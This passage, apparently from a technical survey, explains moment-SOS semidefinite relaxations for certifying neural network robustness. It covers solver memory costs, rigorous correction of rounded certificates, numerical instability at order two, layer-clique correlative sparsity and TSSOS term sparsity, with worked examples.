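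At order one, m is small because the entries of M(1) are all different pseudo-moments, so the solver can treat the matrix itself as the unknown and needs equations only for the constraints. The image classifier has 784 box constraints, three constraints for each of 500 neurons, and the condition E[1] = 1, or 2,285 in total. The linear system takes about 42 megabytes.

At order two, many entries of the matrix stand for the same pseudo-moment. For example, x₁²x₂² arises as x₁² times x₂² and as x₁x₂ times itself. If the solver treats the matrix as the unknown, it needs about 1.7 million equations to keep such entries equal for the eight-layer network. The SOS program needs one equation per monomial, or 916,895 in total. Its linear system still takes 6.7 terabytes, while the moment matrix takes 42 megabytes. For the image classifier, the moment matrix alone takes 5.5 terabytes.

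Since m grows like n²ᵈ, the time per iteration grows like n⁶ᵈ. *A Low-rank Augmented Lagrangian Method for Polyhedral–SDP and Moment-SOS Relaxations* (Hou, Tang and Toh, 2025) gives the same rate for interior-point methods. Memory grows more slowly, like n⁴ᵈ, but it usually runs out first because a solver can run for longer but cannot use more memory than the machine has. Boyer and colleagues use a machine with 264 gigabytes of memory, which can hold the full order-two linear system for 43 variables (255 gigabytes) but not for 44 (303 gigabytes). A processor that performs a trillion operations per second could factor the 43-variable system in about half an hour.

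A solver can fail even at order one if a single matrix covers every layer. Boyer and colleagues tried this on a network for CIFAR-100, an image collection with 100 classes. The solver failed on the image they tested, though they do not say why. Splitting the matrix by layers makes such programs much smaller.

Boyer and colleagues also handle all the rival classes in a single program. They add a binary variable for each rival, require exactly one of these variables to be 1, and subtract the score of the rival whose variable is 1. For ten classes, this adds nine variables and replaces nine programs with one.

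### First-order and low-rank solvers

First-order solvers avoid the m × m system by repeatedly applying simpler corrections, such as removing the matrix's negative eigenvalues and then restoring the linear equations. In a moment program, a solver can make entries for the same monomial equal by averaging them. Low-rank solvers write the matrix as RRᵀ, where R has only a few columns. This takes far less memory and ensures that the matrix is positive semidefinite, but the problem in R is no longer convex. Hou and colleagues therefore alternate between steps on R and single steps on the full matrix, which adjust the rank and help the solver leave points that are not optimal.

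First-order methods converge slowly near the solution, so they usually stop at lower accuracy than interior-point methods. *Optimization Techniques in Quantum Information* (2025) compares several solvers on large moment relaxations, with matrices larger than 1,000 × 1,000. SketchyCGAL, a low-rank solver, often failed to get even the order of magnitude right in an acceptable time, while ProxSDP worked well when only a bound was needed.

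*An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions* (2025) reports that a low-rank solver on GPUs handles certain semidefinite programs of side 170 million within minutes, so the side of the matrix is not always the main obstacle. But low-rank solvers work best with a moderate number of equations, as Hou and colleagues point out, and order-two relaxations have very many.

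Hou and colleagues solve order-two relaxations with up to 80 variables to a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. The relaxation of a portfolio problem has a matrix of side 3,321, about 4.1 million equations and more than 11 million nonnegativity conditions. It uses linear conditions in place of the localizing matrices, so it is not the hierarchy's order-two program. Another problem in 80 variables has no localizing matrices because its only constraint is a single equation. The largest problem they solve with localizing matrices has only 21 variables. For the same relaxation of that problem, their solver gives a bound of −0.01049 and an interior-point method gives −0.01046.

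### From a reported bound to a proof

A solver can meet its stopping criteria and still report a value that is far too high. Hou and colleagues tested their solver and an older one, SDPNAL+, on minimizing a polynomial of degree four in 60 variables. Both reported errors below 10⁻⁶, but their solver gave a minimum of about 0.049 and SDPNAL+ gave about 1.97. Hou and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to a loose test of how closely the moment and SOS solutions match. The 1.97 is the value of the moment program at a point far from optimal, so it is not a lower bound.

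A verifier should therefore take its bound t from the SOS program and correct it for the leftover polynomial r, which is the left side of the certificate minus the right. If we treat the solver's output as exact, we can compute r without rounding. We then add to t any lower bound on r over a box that contains the feasible set.

We can try this on the certificate for the two-neuron network with a constant score of 2.5. Replace 1/√2 by 0.707 wherever it appears, the coefficients of the box constraints by 0.854 and 0.354, and the bound by t = 0.086. The rounded bound is already wrong as a value of the relaxation, which is 0.0858. Expanding the rounded certificate gives, to six decimal places,

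r = −0.000786 + 0.000302x₁ − 0.000302(y₁ + y₂) + 0.0005x₁² + 0.0005x₂².

Interval arithmetic gives x₁ ≥ −1 and 0 ≤ y₁, y₂ ≤ 2, and the squares are at least zero, so r ≥ −0.0023. The margin is therefore at least 0.086 − 0.0023 = 0.0837, which means three-digit coefficients are enough to prove this network robust.

Magron, Allamigeon and colleagues (2014), in *Formal Proofs for Nonlinear Optimization*, automate this correction and check the result in Coq, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. They scale all variables to [0, 1], so every monomial also lies between 0 and 1, and r is at least the sum of its negative coefficients. (The paper prints this inequality in the wrong direction.) Checking the certificates can take longer than finding them. For one polynomial in six variables, finding them took 4.8 seconds and checking them took 26.4.

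The size of the correction depends on both the number of monomials and the solver's tolerance. Suppose the variables of the eight-layer network range over [−1, 1] and the coefficients of r have Euclidean norm 10⁻⁶. There are 916,895 coefficients, so the sum of their absolute values is at most √916,895 times the norm, or about 0.001. If the solver stops when the norm is 10⁻⁴, the correction can reach about 0.1, which may be larger than the margin.

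The multipliers must also be exact sums of squares, but rounding can give a Gram matrix Q slightly negative eigenvalues. If the smallest eigenvalue of Q is at least −δ, then vᵀQv is at least −δ times the number of monomials in v, because each monomial is at most 1 in absolute value on the rescaled box. For the order-two matrix of side 2,278 and δ = 10⁻⁶, subtracting another 0.0023 covers this error. For the multiplier of an inequality g ≥ 0, the correction also includes a factor equal to the largest value of g on the box.

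Alternatively, we can round the certificate to rational numbers and adjust it so that the identity holds exactly. Magron and colleagues note that this method can fail if the SOS program has no strictly feasible point, where all the Gram matrices are positive definite. The same difficulty arises at the optimal t, where the trace of MQ is zero. Q then has a zero eigenvalue, which a small rounding error can make negative. Lowering t slightly can allow Q to stay positive semidefinite after the adjustment.

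Yang and colleagues say that interval arithmetic can easily enclose the errors in a semidefinite bound, so the bound can be corrected rigorously. For binarized networks, they see this as an advantage over mixed-integer programming, which searches over the neurons' signs. If the input to a sign neuron is −1.95 × 10⁻¹⁴, a rounding error can flip its output from −1 to 1. Yang and colleagues do not report corrected bounds.

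### Why higher orders are less reliable

At order two, every ReLU equation forces the moment matrix to be singular. Let p = y(y − z). The relaxation requires E[pq] = 0 for every polynomial q of degree at most two. Since p itself has degree two, E[p²] = 0, so every feasible moment matrix has a zero eigenvalue. The localizing matrices of y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z are also singular, because E[y(y − z)²] and E[(y − z)y²] are both zero. At order one, the ReLU equations do not force the moment matrix to be singular, because p is not a combination of the monomials that index M(1).

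An interior-point method needs positive definite matrices, but the order-two moment program of a ReLU network has no feasible point where all the matrices are positive definite. Hou and colleagues describe the same problem for equations in general and warn that it harms numerical stability. They build the zero directions into the factor R, so the solver never has to approximate them.

For a ReLU network, we can instead replace y² by yz throughout. For each neuron, this removes one row from the moment matrix and one from each of the neuron's two localizing matrices. In the eight-layer network, the moment matrix shrinks from 2,278 to 2,214 rows, and the number of pseudo-moments falls from 916,895 to 773,119. The linear system still takes 4.8 terabytes to store, so the main benefit is numerical.

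Without such a reduction, small constraint violations can cause much larger errors. Nie's example of minimizing x subject to −x² ≥ 0 has no strictly feasible point, and its minimum is 0. If a solver's tolerance allows E[x²] = 10⁻⁸, then E[x] can be −10⁻⁴, an error ten thousand times as large as the tolerance. The SOS program has a matching difficulty, because proving x ≥ −ε takes a multiplier of 1/(4ε), which is 250,000 for ε = 10⁻⁶. Very large multipliers can also be needed as t approaches the optimal value for networks where no certificate attains the bound, such as the two-neuron network at order two.

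Higher powers of a variable can also be hard to tell apart numerically. For a pixel spread evenly over [0.4, 0.6], the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of the moment matrix is about 470 at order one and about 300,000 at order two. The larger this ratio, the more a small rounding error can change the solution of a linear system. Rescaling the pixel to [−1, 1] reduces the ratios to 3 and 14.

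## Correlative sparsity and the layered structure of networks

In a layered network, the constraints link each neuron only to the layer before it. For the network with eight layers of eight neurons, the dense order-two moment matrix has a row for every product of a first-layer neuron and an eighth-layer neuron, even though no constraint contains both. A problem has correlative sparsity when each constraint and each term of the objective involves only a small group of variables. We can then replace the dense matrix with several small ones, one for each group.

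### The graph of variables

To find the groups, we draw a graph with one vertex for each variable. An edge joins two variables if the objective multiplies them together, or if some constraint contains both, even in separate terms. Separate terms count in constraints because the hierarchy multiplies each constraint by other polynomials, which creates new products. It does not multiply the objective, so a linear margin adds no edges.

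A clique is a set of variables in which every two are joined by an edge, and it is maximal if no other variable can be added. The method needs a chordal graph, in which every cycle of four or more vertices has a chord, an edge between two vertices that are not neighbors on the cycle. A graph consisting only of the four-vertex cycle x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄ has no chord. Adding an edge between x₁ and x₃ makes it chordal, with maximal cliques {x₁, x₂, x₃} and {x₁, x₃, x₄}. The enlarged graph is called a chordal extension of the original. Finding the extension with the smallest cliques is NP-hard, so software uses heuristics.

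We can always order the maximal cliques of a chordal graph so that they have the running intersection property, which means that the variables each clique shares with the earlier cliques all lie inside a single earlier clique. Nie and colleagues describe the property as equivalent to chordality, but that is true only if the groups of variables are the graph's maximal cliques. For example, the pairs {x₁, x₂}, {x₂, x₃} and {x₁, x₃} form a triangle, which is chordal, but they don't have the property in any order, because the last pair shares both of its variables with the earlier two and neither of those contains both.

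The property lets us combine local distributions into a global one. Suppose that each clique has a probability distribution, and that any two of these distributions agree on the variables they share. We draw the variables of the first clique, then go through the other cliques in order. In each of these, the variables we have already drawn all lie in a single earlier clique, so they have the right joint distribution, and we can draw the rest conditionally on them.

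An example from Nie and colleagues shows what can go wrong otherwise. The problem is to minimize x₁ + x₂ + x₃, with the three pairs of variables as groups. The constraints require x₁ = x₂ and x₁ = x₃, with values 1, 2 or 3, while (x₂, x₃) must be (1, 2), (2, 1) or (3, 3). Only (3, 3, 3) satisfies all the constraints, so the minimum is 9. But each variable can instead be 1 or 2 with equal probability, with x₁ = x₂ in one pair, x₁ = x₃ in another, and x₂ ≠ x₃ in the third. These pairwise distributions agree on every shared variable, although no joint distribution is consistent with all three. The bound therefore stays at 9/2 at every order from two on.

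### The sparse hierarchy

In 2006, Hayato Waki, Sunyoung Kim, Masakazu Kojima and Masakazu Muramatsu used these cliques to build smaller semidefinite programs, and Lasserre proved a convergence theorem for sparse relaxations in the same year. Let I₁, …, Iₚ be the cliques. Assign each constraint to a clique that contains all its variables, and do the same for each term of the objective f. The unknowns are the pseudo-moments E[xᵅ] of those monomials of degree at most 2d whose variables all lie in one clique. The order-d sparse relaxation minimizes E[f] subject to E[1] = 1 and three conditions for every clique Iₖ:

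- The moment matrix whose rows are the monomials of degree at most d in the variables of Iₖ is positive semidefinite.
- For every inequality assigned to Iₖ, the localizing matrix in the same variables is positive semidefinite.
- For every equation h = 0 assigned to Iₖ, E[hq] = 0 for every polynomial q in the same variables for which hq has degree at most 2d.

If two cliques share a variable, its powers have the same pseudo-moments in both moment matrices, and this is what ties the matrices together.

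The dual program maximizes t subject to an identity f − t = C₁ + … + Cₚ. Each Cₖ involves only the variables in Iₖ and is the sum of a sum of squares (SOS), SOS multiples of the inequalities assigned to Iₖ, and arbitrary polynomial multiples of the equations assigned to Iₖ. Any such identity is also a certificate for the dense hierarchy, so the sparse bound is valid and never exceeds the dense bound of the same order.

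For example, Nie and colleagues minimize x₁² + 4x₁x₂ + 4x₂x₃ − x₃² subject to x₁² + x₂² ≤ 1 and x₂² + x₃² ≤ 1. The cliques are {x₁, x₂} and {x₂, x₃}, and the minimum is −4. The identity

x₁² + 4x₁x₂ + 4x₂x₃ − x₃² + 4 = 2(x₁ + x₂)² + (1 − x₁² − x₂²)
 + 2(x₂ + x₃)² + 3(1 − x₂² − x₃²)

proves this bound, and no term in it contains both x₁ and x₃.

Exploiting sparsity can save a lot of time and memory. On a laptop with 18 gigabytes of memory, Nie and colleagues solved order-two relaxations of random convex problems in which each group had five variables. With 30 variables in total, the sparse program took 0.15 seconds and the dense one took 1,928 seconds. With 50 variables, the sparse program took 0.26 seconds and the dense one ran out of memory. The sparse program loses no accuracy on these problems because convexity makes both bounds exact. That argument does not apply to network problems,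 which are not convex.

### Layers as cliques

Newton and Papachristodoulou begin with a chain that has one input x₀, three ReLU layers of one neuron each, x₁, x₂ and x₃, and one output x₄. The constraints for x₁ contain only x₀ and x₁, those for x₂ contain only x₁ and x₂, and so on down the chain. The graph is a line with four maximal cliques:

{x₀, x₁}, {x₁, x₂}, {x₂, x₃}, {x₃, x₄}.

At order two, each clique's moment matrix has six rows, indexed by 1, the two variables, their squares and their product. The dense matrix for all five variables has 21 rows. Using the cliques reduces the number of pseudo-moments from 126 to 45.

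With several neurons per layer, each neuron's constraints involve that neuron and the whole previous layer, so they also link the previous layer's neurons to one another. Newton and Papachristodoulou take every two adjacent layers as a clique, which gives one more clique than there are hidden layers because the outputs have their own variables. If we write the margin in terms of the last hidden layer, we don't need the output clique. When the cliques are ordered from input to output, each clique after the first shares one layer with the earlier cliques, and that layer lies in the clique just before it, so the running intersection property holds.

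In the network with two inputs and eight layers of eight neurons, the largest clique has 16 variables. Its order-two moment matrix has side C(18, 2) = 153, compared with 2,278 for the dense matrix. There are seven such matrices, and one of side 66 for the inputs and the first layer. The seven large cliques have 4,845 pseudo-moments each and the small one has 1,001. Subtracting 495 for each of the seven shared layers, which would otherwise be counted twice, leaves 31,451 pseudo-moments, compared with 916,895 in the dense program. Even stored in full, the solver's linear system would take about 7.9 gigabytes instead of 6.7 terabytes. The software that Newton and Papachristodoulou use also drops monomials by term sparsity, so its matrices may be even smaller.

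Each additional layer of eight neurons adds 4,350 pseudo-moments and one 153 × 153 matrix, so the program grows linearly with depth. For 100 such layers, the program has 431,651 pseudo-moments, fewer than half as many as the dense program has for eight layers.

| Network | Variables | Dense side, order two | Largest clique | Largest sparse side, order two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, eight layers of 8 | 66 | 2,278 | 16 | 153 |
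| Two inputs, 100 layers of 8 | 802 | 322,806 | 16 | 153 |
| Two inputs, eight layers of 50 | 402 | 81,406 | 100 | 5,151 |
| 784 inputs, two layers of 500 | 1,784 | 1,594,005 | 1,284 | 826,255 |

For width w, the largest matrix has side (w + 1)(2w + 1), which grows like 2w². Exploiting sparsity helps little for the image classifier in the last row, because its inputs and first layer form a clique with almost three quarters of the variables.

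Simplifying the network first can also enlarge the cliques. Removing a neuron that stays off throughout the input box only helps, but substituting out one that stays on puts the previous layer's variables into the next layer's constraints, so cliques that covered two layers may then cover three. Keeping the neuron as a variable, with the linear equation y = z, preserves the layer structure. Constraints that link distant layers enlarge the cliques in the same way.

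### Smaller cliques for wide networks

Yang and colleagues use smaller cliques for binarized networks. In a network with two hidden layers, each clique contains the whole first hidden layer and one more variable, either an input or a neuron of the second hidden layer. For 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 500 neurons, this gives 1,284 cliques of 501 variables each. The order-one matrices have side 502, compared with 1,785 for a single dense matrix.

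These cliques separate the inputs from one another, even though every first-layer constraint contains many inputs. This is allowed at order one because the relaxation multiplies each inequality only by a nonnegative constant, so only the products already in the constraints matter, and none of them multiplies two different inputs together. At order two, the relaxation multiplies each inequality by squares of polynomials in all of its variables, so those variables must lie in one clique. Yang and colleagues therefore restrict their structure to order one.

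Part of the sparsity can still be used at order two. The constraints on each neuron in the last hidden layer involve only that neuron and the layer before, and the linear margin does not link it to its neighbors. The neuron and the whole preceding layer therefore form a valid clique at every order. With width 500, however, the clique's order-two moment matrix has side C(503, 2) = 126,253. The network needs 500 such matrices, each taking about 128 gigabytes and containing 2.7 billion different pseudo-moments. The clique that joins the inputs to the first hidden layer has an even larger matrix, with side 826,255. Order two is therefore impractical for this network if all its weights are nonzero.

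Zero weights remove variables from the constraints, which can shrink the cliques. In Yang and colleagues' tests on random instances, solving the order-one relaxation for a binarized network with 500 inputs and two layers of 100 neurons took 795 seconds with dense weights but 12.5 seconds with ten nonzero weights per neuron.

Yang and colleagues also mention a much finer grouping, in which each group contains just two neurons from adjacent layers. They report that this generally makes computations faster but the bounds much coarser. The pairs violate the running intersection property whenever two adjacent layers have at least two neurons each, although Yang and colleagues claim that they always satisfy it. Let a₁ and a₂ be in one layer and b₁ and b₂ in the next. Whichever of the four pairs comes last, both of its neurons have already appeared, but never together in one pair. The four pairs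 form a ring without a shortcut, like the one above, which explains how the bounds can get worse even at order one.

### What the smaller matrices lose

At order one, the sparse relaxation gives the same bound as the dense one if the sparsity pattern is chordal. The objective and the constraints use only the entries of the matrix M(1) whose two variables share a clique. Robert Grone and colleagues proved in 1984 that if the known entries of a matrix form a chordal pattern and each clique's block is positive semidefinite, we can fill in the missing entries so that the whole matrix is positive semidefinite. Every solution of the sparse program therefore extends to a solution of the dense one with the same value.

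In the chain, for example, the sparse program has no value for E[x₀x₂]. If x₁ has positive variance, we can set

Cov(x₀, x₂) = Cov(x₀, x₁)·Cov(x₁, x₂)/Var(x₁),

as if x₀ and x₂ were related only through x₁. If its variance is zero, a covariance of zero works.

At order two, some of the missing entries must also equal one another because they correspond to the same monomial. For example, the product of x₀² and x₂² is the same monomial as the square of x₀x₂. Grone's theorem doesn't ensure that the entries we fill in satisfy these equalities, so the sparse bound can be lower than the dense one at any order from two on.

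The sparse hierarchy's bounds also converge to the true optimum if the cliques have the running intersection property and each clique's constraints satisfy the Archimedean condition. As the order grows, the pseudo-moments on each clique approach the moments of actual distributions, and the running intersection property lets us combine these into one distribution on the whole feasible set.

The Archimedean condition requires more care here than in the dense hierarchy, where the quadratic input box and the ReLU equations imply it. A clique in the middle of the network contains no input constraints, and its ReLU constraints alone allow arbitrarily large values. To apply the convergence theorem, we should add interval arithmetic bounds on the neurons in each clique, or a ball constraint that follows from those bounds.

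### When a sparse bound is exact

Nie and colleagues characterize exactness in terms of how we can divide the objective among the cliques. Write f = f₁ + … + fₚ, with fₖ in the variables of Iₖ. Some sparse certificate of order d attains the exact minimum f_min if and only if there are polynomials p₁, …, pₚ, each in the variables of its own clique, such that

p₁ + … + pₚ + f_min = 0

and each fₖ + pₖ has a certificate of order d that uses only the constraints of Iₖ. In the example with minimum −4, we can take p₁ = x₂² + 1 and p₂ = 3 − x₂², which moves x₂² from one clique to the other. If no certificate attains the optimal value, the bound is still exact when, for every ε > 0, we can find such polynomials with fₖ + pₖ + ε in place of fₖ + pₖ.

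For a network with L hidden layers, this division has a simple interpretation. A sparse certificate for a lower bound t amounts to a choice of polynomials qₖ(xᵏ), one for each hidden layer, with q_L equal to the margin, such that

q₁(x¹) ≥ t, q₂(x²) ≥ q₁(x¹), …, q_L(xᴸ) ≥ q_{L−1}(xᴸ⁻¹).

The certificate proves each inequality from the constraints of a single clique. Each qₖ is therefore a lower bound on the margin that depends only on the outputs of layer k. Fast verifiers that propagate linear bounds backward through a network use the same idea with linear functions, while the order-d hierarchy allows polynomials of degree up to 2d.

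Consider x₁ = ReLU(x₀) and x₂ = ReLU(x₁ − 1/2), with x₀ between −1 and 1 and margin 1 − x₂. We can choose q₁ = 1 − x₁/2. For 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1, the triangle relaxation of the second neuron gives x₂ ≤ x₁/2, so the margin is at least q₁. Since x₁ ≤ 1, q₁ is at least 1/2, which is the true minimum of the margin. The polynomial q₁ equals the margin only at x₁ = 0 and x₁ = 1, but the bound is exact because the margin reaches its minimum at x₁ = 1.

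Sometimes no polynomial works. Nie and colleagues minimize

x₁² + (x₁x₂ − 1)² + x₂²x₃² + (x₃ − 1)²

with all three variables between −1 and 1. The minimum is 1, and the dense relaxation is exact at order two, because the objective minus 1 equals (x₁x₂ + x₃ − 1)² + (x₁ − x₂x₃)². These squares contain products of x₁ and x₃, which are in different cliques. For a fixed x₂, the first two terms of the objective have minimum 1/(1 + x₂²) and the last two have minimum x₂²/(1 + x₂²). These minima add up to 1 for every x₂, so there is no room for error. An exact division would have to assign exactly 1/(1 + x₂²) to the first clique, and this is not a polynomial.

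We can also bound the loss. At order d, the division uses a polynomial in x₂ of degree at most 2d, and Chebyshev's formula for the best polynomial approximation of 1/(1 + s) on [0, 1] shows that the sparse bound is at most

1 − (3 − 2√2)ᵈ/2.

This is about 0.985 at order two and 0.997 at order three. The bound never becomes exact, but this unavoidable part of the gap shrinks by a factor of almost six with each order. The example is unusual because every value of x₂ in the range belongs to some minimizer. If a problem has only one minimizer, the division has to be exact only at that minimizer.

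Binarized networks always have a suitable division into cliques. Nie and colleagues prove that the sparse hierarchy is exact at some finite order if the running intersection property holds and each clique's equations have only finitely many real solutions. Cliques of hidden binary neurons meet the second condition, but the clique with the continuous inputs does not.

We can nevertheless construct the division directly. Let qₖ(xᵏ) be the smallest margin that can follow the sign pattern xᵏ in layer k. There are finitely many patterns, so some polynomial takes these values, and the inequalities between adjacent layers hold by definition. The earlier arguments for binary variables then provide a certificate for each clique, including the one with the inputs. If no layer has more than w neurons, order 2w + 1 is enough at any depth. For 100 layers of eight neurons this is order 17, whereas the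 dense argument guarantees exactness only at order 801. Order 17 is still impractical, and the argument doesn't extend to ReLU layers, whose outputs take infinitely many values.

The rank test that proves a dense bound exact does not by itself prove a sparse bound exact. In the example with three pairs, every clique passes the test, but the bound is 9/2 and the minimum is 9. Nie and colleagues show that passing the test does prove the sparse bound exact if the cliques are connected and have the running intersection property, and if the moment matrices of all cliques and of their overlaps have the same rank r. The solver's output then gives r global minimizers. For a network, a simpler check is to run it on an input taken from the first clique's moment matrix. If the margin at that input equals the bound, the bound is exact.

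Milan Korda, Victor Magron and Rodolfo Ríos-Zertuche proved convergence rates for the sparse hierarchy. The guaranteed error falls polynomially with the order, at a rate that depends on the size of the largest clique rather than the total number of variables. For layered networks of fixed width, the exponent of the rate therefore does not get worse with depth. When the largest clique is small enough compared with the whole problem, their guarantee requires less computation to reach a given accuracy than the best dense guarantee available at the time. This comparison predates the much faster dense rate that Zhao and Gan claim.

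### Sparse certificates in training

The cliques depend on which variables occur together, not on the coefficients, so problems with the same structure can share them. In *Sparse Sum-of-Squares Layers for Certified Learning*, Gursoy and Mansard (2026) reuse the cliques while training a model that predicts the coefficients of the objective. A sparse program with fixed cliques computes a certified bound, and the training loss depends on that bound. The derivative of the bound with respect to a coefficient is the optimal pseudo-moment of the corresponding monomial, so the small matrices already contain the gradient.

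At N = 384, Gursoy and Mansard's sparse method used 1.7 GiB of memory, while a dense version used 164 GiB. On small problems, the extra equations for the overlaps outweigh the savings. With cliques of four, a single large matrix was faster up to N = 64, but the small matrices were 4.4 times as fast at N = 256. These layers do not verify an existing network. The closest experiment trains pendulum controllers and certifies that an energy function decreases as the pendulums move.

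## Term sparsity and the choice of monomials

Grouping variables into cliques still leaves a matrix row for every monomial in each clique's variables. In the network with eight layers of eight neurons, a clique of two hidden layers has 153 monomials of degree at most two. Of these, 56 are products of two different neurons in the same layer and appear in no constraint. A problem has term sparsity when few monomials occur in it, and we can then drop many entries of the moment matrix.

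A problem can have term sparsity without correlative sparsity. The ball constraint 1 − x₁² − … − xₙ² ≥ 0 contains every variable, so it merges all the variable cliques into one. But it has only n + 1 monomials, none of which contains two different variables.

### The graph of monomials

*TSSOS* (Wang, Magron and Lasserre, 2019) describes term sparsity with a graph whose nodes are the monomials that index the moment matrix. An edge joins u and w if their product uw occurs in the objective or a constraint, or if every variable in uw has an even power.

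We can understand this rule from the Gram matrix of a certificate, whose entry in row u and column w contributes the monomial uw. If uw does not occur in the problem, other entries must cancel it, so we can try setting that entry to zero. The diagonal entries always contribute even monomials, which other entries may need to cancel.

Each localizing matrix has a graph too. For a constraint g ≥ 0, an edge joins u and w if at least one term of guw is even or occurs in the problem. The method then works in rounds:

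1. List the monomials that occur in the problem, together with all even monomials.
2. Draw the graphs, using the current list to decide which edges exist.
3. Add edges until each graph breaks up into suitable groups of monomials, and require a small positive semidefinite matrix for each group.
4. Add every monomial that appears in these small matrices to the list, and return to step 2.

The list never shrinks and contains only monomials of degree at most 2d, so the graphs stop changing after finitely many rounds. We can solve the semidefinite program after any round. As long as each new graph contains the previous one, another round never makes the bound worse.

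Wang and colleagues illustrate the method by minimizing x₁⁴ + x₂⁴ − x₁x₂ subject to 1 − 2x₁² − x₂² ≥ 0. At order two, the monomials are 1, x₁, x₂, x₁², x₁x₂ and x₂². An edge joins x₁ and x₂ because x₁x₂ occurs in the objective, but no edge joins either of them to the other four monomials. The 6 × 6 moment matrix therefore splits into a 4 × 4 block and a 2 × 2 block. The bound is −1/8, which is exact, and the certificate

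x₁⁴ + x₂⁴ − x₁x₂ + 1/8 = (x₁² − x₂²)² + 2(x₁x₂ − 1/4)²

uses only monomials from the larger block.

### Whole components or chordal cliques

The variants of the method differ in how they add edges in step 3. TSSOS completes every connected component, so all the monomials in a component share one block. Chordal-TSSOS, introduced in a companion paper, adds only enough edges to make the graph chordal and uses one matrix for each maximal clique. In the example above, the graph is already chordal, so the 4 × 4 block splits further into the cliques {1, x₁², x₂²} and {1, x₁x₂}. Each square in the certificate uses monomials from only one of these cliques, so the bound remains exact.

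Like the relaxations based on variable cliques, both variants impose only some of the dense program's conditions, so they are sound but can be looser than the dense program of the same order.

When the blocks are whole connected components, the final bound equals the dense bound of the same order. To prove this, Wang and colleagues take any solution of the final sparse program and set the missing pseudo-moments to zero. Since the graphs have stopped changing, no entry outside the blocks shares a monomial with an entry inside them, so the zeros are consistent with the existing values. The full matrix has positive semidefinite blocks and zeros elsewhere, so it is also positive semidefinite. Every sparse solution therefore extends to a dense solution with the same value. If the description of the feasible set is Archimedean, the final bounds also converge to the true minimum as the order increases.

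Chordal cliques lack this guarantee. Filling the missing matrix entries between overlapping cliques with zeros can destroy positive semidefiniteness, and filling them with other values may give the same monomial two different values. Magron and Wang give a polynomial in three variables whose minimum is 0. With a smallest chordal extension, the graph stops changing immediately and the bound stays at about −0.00355, whereas completing the connected component gives the exact minimum.

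In return, chordal cliques can give much smaller matrices than whole components. Magron and Wang minimize the generalized Rosenbrock function, a standard test problem, over the unit ball at relaxation order two. With 20 variables, both methods gave a bound of 18.25 in the first round, but chordal cliques took 0.19 seconds and whole components took 8.2 seconds. With 60 variables, the chordal program had matrices no larger than 61 × 61 and took 6.6 seconds. The program using whole components had a 178 × 178 block and returned no result.

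Another way to reduce computation is to require scaled diagonally dominant Gram matrices, which reduces the problem to many 2 × 2 matrices. For problems without constraints, Magron and Wang prove that the first round of term sparsity always gives a bound at least as good as this method does. They compare the two on a network of 50 oscillators, where the task is to show that an energy function is positive for all states up to some size. Term sparsity took 0.89 seconds and reached a size limit of 2, the same as the dense program, while the scaled diagonally dominant method took 70 seconds and reached only about 1.5.

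### One neuron at order two

Neural network encodings contain many linear terms, which these test problems mostly lack. The one-neuron problem of minimizing 3x/4 − y subject to 3 + 2x − x² ≥ 0, y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and y² − xy = 0 shows the effect of these linear terms. The monomials in this problem are 1, x, y, x², xy and y², the same six that index the order-two moment matrix.

The constant 1 therefore has an edge to each of the other five nodes. There are only two more edges, one between x and y because xy occurs, and one between x² and y² because x²y² is even. This graph is chordal, with maximal cliques

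{1, x, y}, {1, x², y²}, {1, xy}.

The graph is also connected, so TSSOS restores the full 6 × 6 matrix in the first round, while Chordal-TSSOS replaces that matrix with two 3 × 3 matrices and one 2 × 2 matrix.

The certificate that proved the exact bound of −3/4 cannot be used with these cliques, because it contains the square y²(3 − y)², which multiplies y by y², and the graph has no edge between these two monomials. Another certificate could still prove the same bound, but direct computation gives a first-round Chordal-TSSOS bound of −7/8, the same as at order one.

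The bound can't be lower than −7/8, because the order-one certificate uses only the monomials 1, x and y, which share a clique. To show that it is no higher, start from the order-one solution and lower E[x²] from 4 to 4 − ε. Keep E[x] = 1/2, and let y − x/2 be the constant ½√(4 − ε). The objective is then 1/8 − ½√(4 − ε), which approaches −7/8 as ε shrinks. For the higher moments, choose

- E[x³] = 19/2 − 2ε, E[x⁴] = 20 and E[x²y] = 13;
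- E[x³y] = E[x²y²] = E[xy³] = E[y⁴] = E[x²]E[y²];
- E[xy²] = E[y³] = R, where R is very large.

The three clique matrices are positive semidefinite, and the conditions from y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and the ReLU equation hold for small ε. The localizing matrix of the range constraint, which excluded the order-one solution in the dense program, is now approximately

| | 1 | x | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | ε | 0 | −4.25 |
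| **x** | 0 | 11 | 23.5 |
| **y** | −4.25 | 23.5 | 2R − 2.5 |

For any ε > 0, a large enough R makes this matrix positive semidefinite. We can choose R freely because none of the three clique matrices contains E[xy²] or E[y³]. The dense program's moment matrix contains both, and multiplying the ReLU equation by x adds the constraint E[xy²] = E[x²y].

In the second round, the localizing matrices from the first round add x²y and y³ to the list through y ≥ 0, and x³ and xy² through y ≥ x. The range constraint adds x³y, and the ReLU equation adds xy³. The list then contains every monomial of degree at most four, so the second round is the dense order-two program, which gives the exact bound of −3/4. TSSOS also reaches the dense program in its second round, which adds the ReLU equation multiplied by x and by y.

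### Sign symmetries

We can predict the final blocks of TSSOS from the problem's sign symmetries, without running the rounds. A sign symmetry is a set of variables whose signs we can flip together without changing any monomial in the problem. In the example from Wang and colleagues, flipping the signs of both x₁ and x₂ leaves x₁⁴, x₂⁴, x₁x₂, x₁² and x₂² unchanged. They prove that two monomials end up in the same block exactly when every sign symmetry leaves their product unchanged, which is why x₁ and x₂ never join the other four monomials. The theorem assumes that the matrix starts with all monomials of degree at most d, and a smaller starting set can give finer blocks.

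The same argument yields a sparse version of Putinar's theorem. If a polynomial is positive on a set with an Archimedean description, it has a certificate whose multipliers contain only monomials that every sign symmetry preserves.

ReLU encodings have no sign symmetries. Each neuron's output y appears as a linear term in y ≥ 0, and each input with a nonzero weight appears as a linear term in some inequality y ≥ z. Flipping the sign of any variable therefore changes the sign of some monomial, so TSSOS ends with the full moment matrix at every order.

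For some other activation functions, the biases affect the sign symmetry. The squared neuron y = (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)² expands into terms in x₁², x₁x₂ and x₂², so flipping the signs of both inputs leaves y unchanged. Adding a bias b inside the square creates the terms 2bw₁x₁ and 2bw₂x₂, which break this symmetry. An input range that is not centered at zero also breaks it, because its quadratic constraint contains a linear term, like the 2x in the one-neuron problem.

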